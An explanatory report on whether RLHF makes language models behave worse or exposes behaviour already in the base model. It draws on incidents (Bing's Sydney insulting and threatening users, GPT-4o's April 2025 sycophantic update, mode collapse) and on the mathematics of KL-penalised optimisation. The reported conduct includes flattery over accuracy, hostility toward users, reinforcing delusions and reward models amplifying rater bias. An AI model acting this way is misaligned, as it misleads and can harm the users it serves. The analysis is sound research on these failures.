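# Does RLHF make language models behave worse, or reveal behaviour that was already there?

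## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continues text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, and later used it for ChatGPT. Developers hoped that RLHF would make models more truthful and less harmful as well as more useful. To a degree it did, but models trained with it still behave badly. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reported that the models still wrote toxic and biased text, made up facts, and in most cases followed a user's instruction even where the result could do harm. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent studies that find sycophancy in leading models.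 Sycophancy means agreeing with, deferring to or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

The training may have made such behaviour more common, or the model may already have behaved this way before any human rater saw an answer, in which case the training only exposed the behaviour or failed to remove it. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how developers build an assistant and defining "more common" more carefully than is usual in the debate.

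### From base model to assistant

A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that begins "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's large base model, continues with George W. Bush, then a governor, a senator, an internet gambling law and fragments of calendar data. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

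A base model's output contains no user and no assistant unless the prompt sets up a conversation. Researchers often do this by placing a few sample exchanges before the question (a few-shot prompt). In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix, chosen through a contest in which two of the researchers spent an hour each. Part of the apparent gap between a base model and an assistant therefore comes from the prompt.

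Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. The objective is still next-token prediction. Special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's, and from then on the model answers in the assistant's role. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations written by contractors. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them synthetic and some generated by GPT-4o, a model that had itself been through preference training. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own study. It makes the effects of RLHF harder to isolate, because a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that has had only SFT may still reflect the preferences of another model's raters.

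The preference stage comes next. In its original form it needs a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The reward model assigns a single number r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x, and its training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer the rater preferred, y_l the one the rater rejected, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores is thus an estimate of the log odds that a rater would pick one answer over the other. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the target was noisy from the start.

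The language model then writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers that score well. Left alone, this process finds answers that score highly for bad reasons, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the distribution the model started with:

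maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference copy. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the answers π writes, of the log of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Ouyang and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference, and Lambert describes an instruction-tuned model as the usual choice. With such a reference, the penalty limits how far preference training moves the model from the SFT model, but not how far SFT had already moved it from the base model.

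Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, aims at the same objective with a simpler procedure that has no separate reward model. The developer trains the model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference copy. Here, "preference stage" refers to both methods.

A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and used RLVR as the last training step, on roughly 10,000 prompts according to Lambert. RLVR involves no human preferences, so if a behaviour changes during this stage, training on raters' preferences is not the immediate cause.

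Developers usually run SFT first, then the preference stage, then RLVR, but some depart from this order. The models examined in *Represented but misread* (2026) include Apertus 1.5 8B, which had reinforcement learning before DPO, and OLMo 3 7B, whose developers trained one version from the base model by reinforcement learning without SFT. Developers of some of the largest models of 2026, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, train several specialist copies and then distil them into one model, so "before RLHF" may not refer to any single checkpoint. The cleanest evidence comes from a lineage (a base model and the checkpoints trained from it) whose developer has released the intermediate checkpoints.

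### Two meanings of "RLHF"

Strictly, RLHF is only the version of the preference stage that uses a reward model, but people often use the term for all of post-training. This looser use dates back to the first products. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, describes RLHF as having labelers both write demonstrations and rank outputs, which makes SFT part of RLHF. Lambert notes that the term has become synonymous with several overlapping approaches.

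Some disputes about RLHF are mostly about what the term covers. This report uses "post-training" for all the training after the base model, and "preference stage" for only the part that trains on preferences, such as DPO. Suppose a base model rarely flatters people, but does so often after SFT and equally often after DPO. "RLHF made the model flatter people" is then true if "RLHF" means post-training, but false if it means the preference stage. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers usually blame the preference stage for sycophancy but seldom test it against earlier stages. Results from their own checkpoints suggest that the stages have different effects.

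### Prevalence, elicitability and capacity

In a common failure, a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation, and the model agrees, even though the capital is Canberra. The question "How sycophantic is this model?" could refer to any of three quantities.

Prevalence is how often the behaviour occurs over a stated set of ordinary prompts. To measure it, one could collect a thousand messages in which users make honest mistakes of this sort and count how many times the model agrees with the mistake.

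Elicitability is how often the behaviour occurs under a stated amount of deliberate effort to produce it. For example, the user might insist three times, claim to teach geography, or instruct the model to agree with everything. The effort must be reported with the rate, because a rate after one polite objection is not comparable to a rate after a hundred automated attempts.

Capacity is whether the model can produce the behaviour under the strongest elicitation tried. This is trivial for agreeing about Sydney, since any model that can write the sentence has the capacity. Whether a model can write working instructions for making a dangerous chemical is a serious question. A researcher can demonstrate capacity by eliciting the behaviour, but failing to elicit it shows only that the methods tried did not work.

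These terms refine a distinction that evaluation researchers already draw. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) counts sycophancy among the propensities and criticises the usual way of measuring them. A single summary score depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark, which is why the definition of prevalence above needs the words "a stated set". Scores also often mix tendency with ability. A model that doesn't know Australia's capital may agree with a user who says it is Sydney, and a benchmark that doesn't check whether the model knows the answer will count that agreement as sycophancy.

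Testing can also miss a behaviour because it is rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume tested. If a behaviour occurs once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of catching it, while a service that handles a billion requests will produce around a thousand cases. A failure first seen after release could therefore be due to either the training or the larger number of requests.

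Whether training made InstructGPT more toxic depends on which quantity is measured. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the openings of texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and compared how toxic the continuations were. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT was about 25% less toxic than GPT-3. With no instruction, this advantage disappeared but InstructGPT was no worse, although the researchers had deliberately oversampled toxic openings, so even this comparison does not measure prevalence in ordinary use. When instructed to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, probably because it was better at following instructions. The same request may have been weak elicitation for GPT-3, which had never learned to carry out requests, so the result does not settle which model would be more toxic under methods suited to each.

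### The two accounts and what they predict

The increase account is that post-training makes a behaviour more prevalent or easier to elicit than it was in the base model. One version, from 2023, is the claim that training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit, though not necessarily more prevalent.

The pre-existing account is that the base model already had the behaviour. This account has two forms, which people tend to confuse although they predict different things. In the unnoticed form, the behaviour was as common in the base model as it is after post-training, but nobody saw it because hardly anyone converses with base models. In the suppressed form, the behaviour was more common in the base model, and post-training has removed only some of it.

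| Account | Prevalence, before → after | Elicitability, before → after | Capacity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | Rises, unless only elicitability does | Rises, unless only prevalence does | Present or absent → present |
| Pre-existing, unnoticed | About the same | About the same | Present → present |
| Pre-existing, partly suppressed | Higher → lower, but not zero | Falls, or stays put if the suppression is shallow | Present → present |

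The capacity column is nearly useless for choosing between the rows. If a researcher gets a base model to flatter someone, that shows the capacity existed before training, which is consistent with every row. Capacity would help decide only if no method could draw a behaviour from the base model and the behaviour then appeared after training, which would support the increase account. A jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's training) that works on a finished assistant is no more helpful, because it shows elicitability only after training, with no measurement from before training to compare it with.

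OpenAI's 2022 announcement contains early forms of both accounts. In it, OpenAI suggests that the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach the model little that was new. OpenAI also warns that models trained to follow instructions may become more susceptible to misuse. These claims are compatible because the first is about capacity and the second is about elicitability.

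Even if the argument from small compute is right about capacity, it does not carry over to prevalence. Lambert points out that a few thousand examples are enough to change a model's behaviour substantially. The switch from continuing text to answering questions is an enormous change in prevalence, and it took little compute. The premise that post-training uses little compute is also becoming less accurate. Lambert holds a version of the same view, which he calls the elicitation theory of post-training, but expects it to stay correct only for lighter recipes. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, already used about 5% of its compute on post-training, and the share going to reinforcement learning has grown since.

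Measuring behaviour before post-training is the hardest part, because a plain question, a few-shot prompt and an imitation chat transcript can each give a different rate in the base model. Saying that a behaviour was "as common in the base model" is therefore meaningful only if the prompt is specified. There is also no reason to expect the same answer for all behaviours, or for all three quantities of a single behaviour. Post-training could easily make flattery more common and slurs less common, or make slurs rarer in ordinary use but easier to get on request.

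The answer determines what a developer should change. If the preference stage raises a behaviour, the developer should change the instructions to raters, the preference data or the reward model. If SFT raises it, cleaning the preference data will do little, and the developer should fix the example answers, including those written by other models. If the behaviour was already common in the base model, the options are to change the pretraining data or to train more strongly against the behaviour afterwards. If it stays easy to elicit whatever the training does, the developer has to rely on safeguards at deployment, such as output filters and monitoring for misuse. Yang and colleagues add that the answer also affects who is held responsible, because blaming the preference stage tends to put the fault in what people like to hear, whereas developers decide what goes into the fine-tuning data.

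## Anecdotes and incidents from deployed chatbots

Users of deployed chatbots have supplied some of the best-known evidence in this dispute, but much of it has turned out to be weaker than it first seemed. People blamed RLHF for the odd habits of a model that OpenAI had not trained with it. They also blamed it for the hostility of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which may not have been trained with it either. OpenAI published far more about the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, but even that record does not cover the base model.

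### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft began letting people on a waiting list use a chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, in its search engine, Bing. When one user asked where the film *Avatar 2* was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and wrote "You have not been a good user". It told another user, who had published its hidden instructions, "My rules are more important than not harming you". Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected eleven such cases in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023) and thought them worse than the ChatGPT jailbreaks he had seen.

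Hubinger blamed Sydney's behaviour on poor fine-tuning, and raised the possibility that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. Proponents of the "Waluigi effect", the 2023 claim that training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit, blamed the training method itself and cited Sydney as evidence. Critics replied that Microsoft might have fine-tuned the model badly. ChatGPT had also been through post-training, yet users had great difficulty getting it to threaten them.

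It is still unclear whether Sydney had been through RLHF. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued within days that it had not. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, repeated the idea as speculation that matched some of his own suspicions. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, Gwern guessed that Microsoft had received an early GPT-4 from OpenAI and, in a rush to launch before Google, fine-tuned it on sample dialogues.

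Several facts fit this guess. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4. When the chatbot launched, Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft, described its training without mentioning RLHF. The *Wall Street Journal*, which commenters quoted in the same discussion, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing to launch without more training. Gwern took the matter as settled, but Microsoft had confirmed only that the model was an early GPT-4, and "more training" may not have meant RLHF.

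Charles Duhigg, however, reported in a *New Yorker* article of December 2023 that Microsoft did use RLHF, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from its version of GPT-4. He doesn't say when, so this may have happened after the bad publicity. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing's chatbot, wrote on 1 March 2023 that its new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Some Bing models had therefore had RLHF about three weeks after launch, but the models people used in the first week may not have. On balance the evidence leans towards little or no RLHF at launch, but it is too weak to support an argument.

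If Gwern was right that Sydney never went through preference training, Sydney's behaviour is not evidence that this stage makes models worse. It could still be evidence against post-training more broadly. Microsoft had been building chatbots for years, and Gwern suspected that the model picked up its manner from old dialogue data full of small talk and emoji. Testing that would have required running the same conversations on the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI did not offer to the public.

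Other parts of the product could have contributed. Microsoft placed a set of hidden rules before each conversation, and commenters traced some of the chatbot's stranger phrases to them. The chatbot could also search the web, where it found articles and posts about its own misbehaviour. After the first week, Microsoft blamed long sessions, of 15 or more questions, and the chatbot's tendency to copy the user's tone. Parakhin described a more specific fault, in which the model lost track of who had written what and continued an argument instead of replying to it. A base model treats the transcript of a quarrel the same way, which suggests that the fine-tuning had not fully taken effect.

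The conversations in circulation also differed greatly in how hard the user had pushed. The question about *Avatar 2* was ordinary, but a *New York Times* journalist got a list of destructive fantasies, including the manufacture of a deadly virus, after asking what the "darkest part" of the chatbot's "shadow self" wanted. The *Avatar 2* exchange is one data point about how common such behaviour is, while the interview is evidence only about whether it can be elicited. One commenter guessed that invented sources were far more common than threats and objected that threats dominated Hubinger's list. Hubinger, who had not meant the list as a representative sample, answered that he had chosen cases where the model did what its makers presumably did not want.

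A lack of complaints is also weak evidence of how a chatbot behaved. Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". But Willison, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to a complaint that a user in India had posted on Microsoft's forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. The user described the same arguing and insults.

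### Mode collapse and text-davinci-002

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time, even where many answers would do. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, describes a case in text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model that OpenAI sold access to. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, the model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer to the question, often assigning more than 99% probability to a single next token. When Janus rewrote part of the answer and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same closing sentence. Its most likely random number between 0 and 100 was 97, while the original GPT-3, called davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest.

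Janus first published this under the title "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, though the guess was reasonable because reinforcement learning can eliminate all but the highest-scoring answers. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Janus apologised for helping to spread the error. Janus had spent months discussing the model's oddities "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, none of whom objected.

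OpenAI then published an index of its models, which listed text-davinci-002 under FeedME, a method of supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explained at the time that the next model, text-davinci-003, was the one trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

FeedME does involve human judgement, because raters chose the outputs. In an answer that a commenter quoted under Janus's update, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF and already had these habits, supervised fine-tuning on their outputs could have passed the habits on.

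Researchers at Conjecture, where Janus had done the original work, tested text-davinci-003 in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) and found that it did not show the fixation on 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model did not consistently spread its probability more widely than the fine-tuned models. The researchers also revisited a joke story about a lawyer hired by an AI, which text-davinci-002 had kept ending with the narrator walking out. When they gave the opening to davinci, which had no post-training, the narrator left in six of ten completions, so post-training cannot explain that result.

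The original comparison also used the wrong base model, davinci. Commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both descended from code-davinci-002. The Conjecture researchers therefore lost one of their results, a prompt on which davinci had looked by far the most collapsed model. They found no example as clear with code-davinci-002.

They suggested that RLHF might even protect against collapse, because the KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model's varied output, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. This argument is weaker when the penalty is measured from the SFT model, as InstructGPT's was, because it then preserves any narrowing that SFT has already caused.

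Gwern was not persuaded by the check, for a good reason. The researchers had measured how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were, but a model can vary its wording freely and still always end on the same subject. Janus had passed on an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that OpenAI accidentally over-trained to produce positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its text ended up at a wedding party. Such a model's next-token probabilities could look normal. In Gwern's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote less varied poetry than text-davinci-002, which in turn wrote less varied poetry than davinci. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern attributes the loss of variety to post-training in general, whether by RLHF or by instruction-tuning.

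Post-training may well cause mode collapse, and RLHF may cause some of it. But the model that made the idea famous is no evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible. It was easy to wrongly attribute that model's behaviour to RLHF because outsiders see only the finished model and can't easily check a plausible story about its training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the chatbot praised almost anything. Willison's favourite example came from a Reddit user who had proposed a business selling excrement on a stick. The chatbot called the idea "genius" and, by the user's account, recommended putting $30,000 into it. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version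 of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

In its brief first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described a mechanism. The update used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal for reinforcement learning. The training combines several signals with different weights, so adding one can reduce the influence of the others. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably also encouraged sycophancy.

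OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured it. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

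This case is much stronger than Sydney because the bad model can be compared with the previous version of GPT-4o, which had served the same public through the same product until days before. Capability had probably not changed much, and OpenAI knew what it had altered in training. Its staff could also rule out causes that outsiders could not. Willison obtained the system prompts from before and after the first fix and at first blamed a line that told the model to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI later confirmed that the line was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

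The thumbs signal probably mattered, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data, and OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish a version of the model trained with everything except the thumbs signal, which would have isolated that signal's effect. The two accounts also do not quite match, since the first describes thumbs feedback as an established part of training and the second describes an additional signal.

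Even a perfect comparison of GPT-4o before and after the update would leave out the base model, since both versions had been through SFT and reinforcement learning. Suppose the old version flattered users without cause in 10% of conversations and the new one in 25%. If the base model, set up as an assistant, would have done so in 2%, then post-training increased the behaviour and the update increased it further. If the base model would have done so in 40%, then post-training had suppressed most of the behaviour and the update brought some of it back. Everything OpenAI published is compatible with both possibilities. Its remark about a signal "holding sycophancy in check" doesn't show that the sycophancy was already in the base model, because it could have come from SFT or other rewards as easily as from pretraining. The episode is good evidence that a change in post-training can make a model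 more sycophantic than its predecessor, but it doesn't show whether the model became more sycophantic than its base model.

### The arithmetic of an anecdote

Bayes' rule makes the weakness of such cases exact. For the increase account against the pre-existing account, after someone reports an anecdote:

new odds = old odds × P(anecdote | increase) / P(anecdote | pre-existing)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the view that RLHF makes models behave worse, then sees a screenshot of a chatbot insulting its user. If RLHF made chatbots ruder, a screenshot like this was very likely to turn up, say with a probability of 95%. It was just as likely if the base model was already capable of rudeness and training removed only some of it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 2. A hundred more screenshots of the same kind would not change them either.

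Popular chatbots hold so many conversations that at least one bad incident is likely whether RLHF worsens behaviour or only reveals it. Suppose a base model, set up as an assistant, insults people in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. If RLHF only reveals existing behaviour, the finished chatbot insults people at the same rate; if RLHF makes it worse, suppose the rate is ten times higher. Over a million conversations, the chance of at least one insult is about 99.995% at the lower rate and even closer to 100% at the higher. Someone who learns only that an insult happened therefore has almost no evidence about whether the rate increased tenfold.

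Counting insults in a random sample of conversations gives much stronger evidence of how common they are. Finding ten in 100,000 conversations is about 1.2 million times as likely if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 as it is if the rate is 1 in 100,000. But the calculation needs the total number of conversations, a sample that nobody picked for its shock value, and a rate for the base model. The famous incidents had none of these. After the GPT-4o rollback, *Rolling Stone* described people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Zvi Mowshowitz relayed the cases in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025) and added that he would love to know how often this happens.

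Rates have now been measured for some behaviours. Anthropic reported in 2026, as quoted by Willison, that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations it examined in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for spirituality. A journalist who collected only conversations about spirituality would get a much worse impression of the same model. These figures are far more useful than screenshots, but they also describe only a finished assistant.

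Counting incidents wouldn't remove the confounds either. Sydney had a different system prompt from ChatGPT, had access to the web, and ran on a more capable model. A more capable model may keep up a hostile character for longer and respond better to strange prompts, whatever its post-training. Someone who compares this year's chatbot with last year's can easily mistake an effect of scale for an effect of the training method.

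The likelihood ratio depends on the question. A surge of complaints within days of the GPT-4o update was far more likely if the update had made the model more flattering than if it had not, so people were right to change their opinion of the update. But the complaints were about equally likely whether or not post-training had raised flattery above the base model's level, so the ratio for that question is close to 1.

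An authentic transcript proves that the deployed model can produce the behaviour under at least one prompt. Hubinger could not be certain that all his examples were real, but he included only those with screenshots and noted that they were all repetitive in a way that a human would find hard to fake. Such proof is useful when a developer has assumed that a behaviour cannot happen, or has not thought to test for it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process when users posted their conversations, and it began adding one after the rollback.

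## Theoretical arguments about what preference training does to a behaviour's odds

Theory can show, to some extent, whether preference training raised or lowered the rate of a behaviour, while incidents cannot. This is possible because the KL-penalised objective behind RLHF has an exact solution, from which the rate can be found with a short calculation.

### The exact optimum

For any prompt x, one distribution over answers maximises the objective:

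π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

As before, π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers y, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

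*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, proves this by rewriting the objective for a single prompt as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, the model in training. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is π*. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's answers, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and adds that the maximum is unique. DPO rearranges the formula to express the reward through the ratio of π to π_ref, so it needs no separate reward model.

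The optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to β. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the optimum unchanged. We therefore can't tell from β how hard the training pushed unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

### From single answers to a behaviour

Let B be a behaviour that each answer either shows or does not, such as agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Add up the new probabilities of the answers that show B, divide by the total for the rest, and Z cancels:

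odds of B after training = odds of B before × M_B / M_rest

M_B is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers that show B, and M_rest is the same average over its other answers. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p).

Suppose the base model is the reference and shows B in 5% of its answers to some prompt, so the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and every answer without B gets a reward of 0. If raters favour B, so that every answer with B gets a reward of 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and B appears in about 89% of answers. If raters disfavour B, so that those answers get −0.5, the odds shrink by the same factor and B appears in about 0.04% of answers.

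A gap of 0.5 is modest. The reward model's training puts its scores on a log-odds scale, where 0.5 means that raters choose the answer with B about 62% of the time, or 1.65 times for every time they reject it. Dividing by a β of 0.1 raises that 1.65 to the tenth power. A weak enough penalty can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into near-universal behaviour in the model. With β at 1, the same raters would have moved B only from 5% to 8%.

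Now add a prompt that multiplies the odds of B by 1,000.

| Model | B on the ordinary prompt | B on the eliciting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 98% |
| After RLHF, raters disfavour B by 0.5 | 0.04% | 26% |
| After RLHF, raters favour B by 0.5 | 89% | 99.99% |

The assistant in the middle row almost never misbehaves on one prompt but misbehaves a quarter of the time on the other. The base model in the top row misbehaves far more on both. Misbehaviour that is easy to elicit after RLHF is therefore not evidence that RLHF increased it, and someone who tests only the assistant can't tell whether it did.

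The table assumes that the reward gap is the same on both prompts, but the gap can differ because the formula applies to each prompt separately. For RLHF to raise B above the base model's rate on the eliciting prompt, the reward model must score B higher than the alternatives on that prompt. This could well happen, because a reward model that favours doing what the user asked may give toxic text a good score when the user asks for it. That would fit what Ouyang and colleagues saw when they told InstructGPT to be toxic.

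The reference model is usually the SFT model, although the papers discussed below often call it the "base". A theorem can therefore correctly show that preference training makes a behaviour more likely than it was in the SFT model, even where post-training as a whole has made it rarer.

### Why zero stays zero, and how real training departs from the optimum

In this idealised picture, the optimum multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), which is positive for any finite reward. An answer with zero probability under the reference model therefore stays at zero, and every other answer keeps some probability, however small.

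This supports the pre-existing account only as a claim about what the model is able to do. In the example, B rose from 5% to 89% without the model gaining any new ability, and a user would call that an increase. Exact zeros also hardly matter in practice, because a language model gives almost any string of text at least a tiny probability.

Real training can raise an answer's odds by more or less than the theoretical optimum would. The optimum sets the answers to each prompt independently, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes it more agreeable about geography may also change what it writes about medicine. The network can therefore become likely to give an answer that no reward model scored. Reinforcement learning also works only on answers that the model samples, so an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will not turn up during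 training, however high its reward would be.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest gain in reward possible for a given KL divergence and compared it with what PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, achieved. They tested a one-billion-parameter model on summarising Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model on giving safe answers. Even after an extensive search for good settings, both algorithms gained only a fraction of the possible reward. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the limit.

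So the models trained with PPO and GRPO had moved further from the reference than their gain in reward required. That extra movement may have raised or lowered the odds of B. The formula is a good guide to the direction in which the reward pushes, but it is less reliable for predicting where a particular model ends up.

Errors in the reward model matter more as the penalty weakens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage depends on the exponential of the error divided by β. If the reward model overrates B by 0.1, the error multiplies the odds of B by 2.7 when β is 0.1 and by 148 when β is 0.02. Averaging several reward models helps with random errors, but the proof of this assumes that the errors average out to zero, so a bias that all the raters share would remain.

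### When rater bias amplifies sycophancy

Agreement with the user is an obvious candidate for a shared bias, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the exact optimum to it. They define a model's sycophancy as its rate of agreement on prompts where the user states or implies something false. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a large value in their paper means strong optimisation.)

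Their central result holds for any measurable behaviour. The change that training produces equals the covariance, across the reference model's own answers, between the behaviour and exp(r/β), divided by Z. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, with probability p before training, this becomes

change in probability = p(1 − p) · (M_B − M_rest) / Z

Sycophancy on a prompt therefore rises exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, this reduces to agreeing answers having a higher average reward.

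The effect of strong optimisation is harder to predict, because it depends on an exponential average that is heavily influenced by the few best-scoring answers. For example, suppose all corrections score 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 1%, perhaps very charming ones, score 1. Agreement has the lower average reward. Weak optimisation (β = 1) reduces agreement from 5% to about 4%, but under strong optimisation (β = 0.1) the top 1% dominate the average and agreement rises to about 92%. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy under weak optimisation and greatly increase it under strong optimisation, so a small pilot run may be falsely reassuring.

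Shapira and colleagues also note that the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user, and they conclude that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. This conclusion is too reassuring when the reward gap is large. With the factor of 148 from the earlier example, a model that agrees with a falsehood once in 10,000 answers would come to agree about once in 68. The absolute change is small, but it would be noticeable across a service with millions of users.

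Optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one, so Shapira and colleagues look for the source of the reward gap in raters' comparisons. Only pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one can separate the two groups of answers. For each such pair, they take the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If the reward model's assumptions about raters hold and it has unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the groups. If the assumptions fail, the average still shows which group has the higher mean reward, provided it is large enough compared with the reward model's error.

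Even if raters usually prefer agreement, training on their preferences may not make a model more sycophantic. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is glaring, the average log odds of choosing agreement are slightly negative. Weak optimisation would then make the model a little less sycophantic.

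Raters who reward whichever side the user has taken will teach the reward model to favour agreement rather than a particular opinion, so including equal numbers of users on both sides of a topic does not prevent the bias. Other researchers have measured such a preference in real comparison data. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. Because of the second possibility, they conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. OpenAI added ratings from users who judged answers to their own prompts when it trained the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

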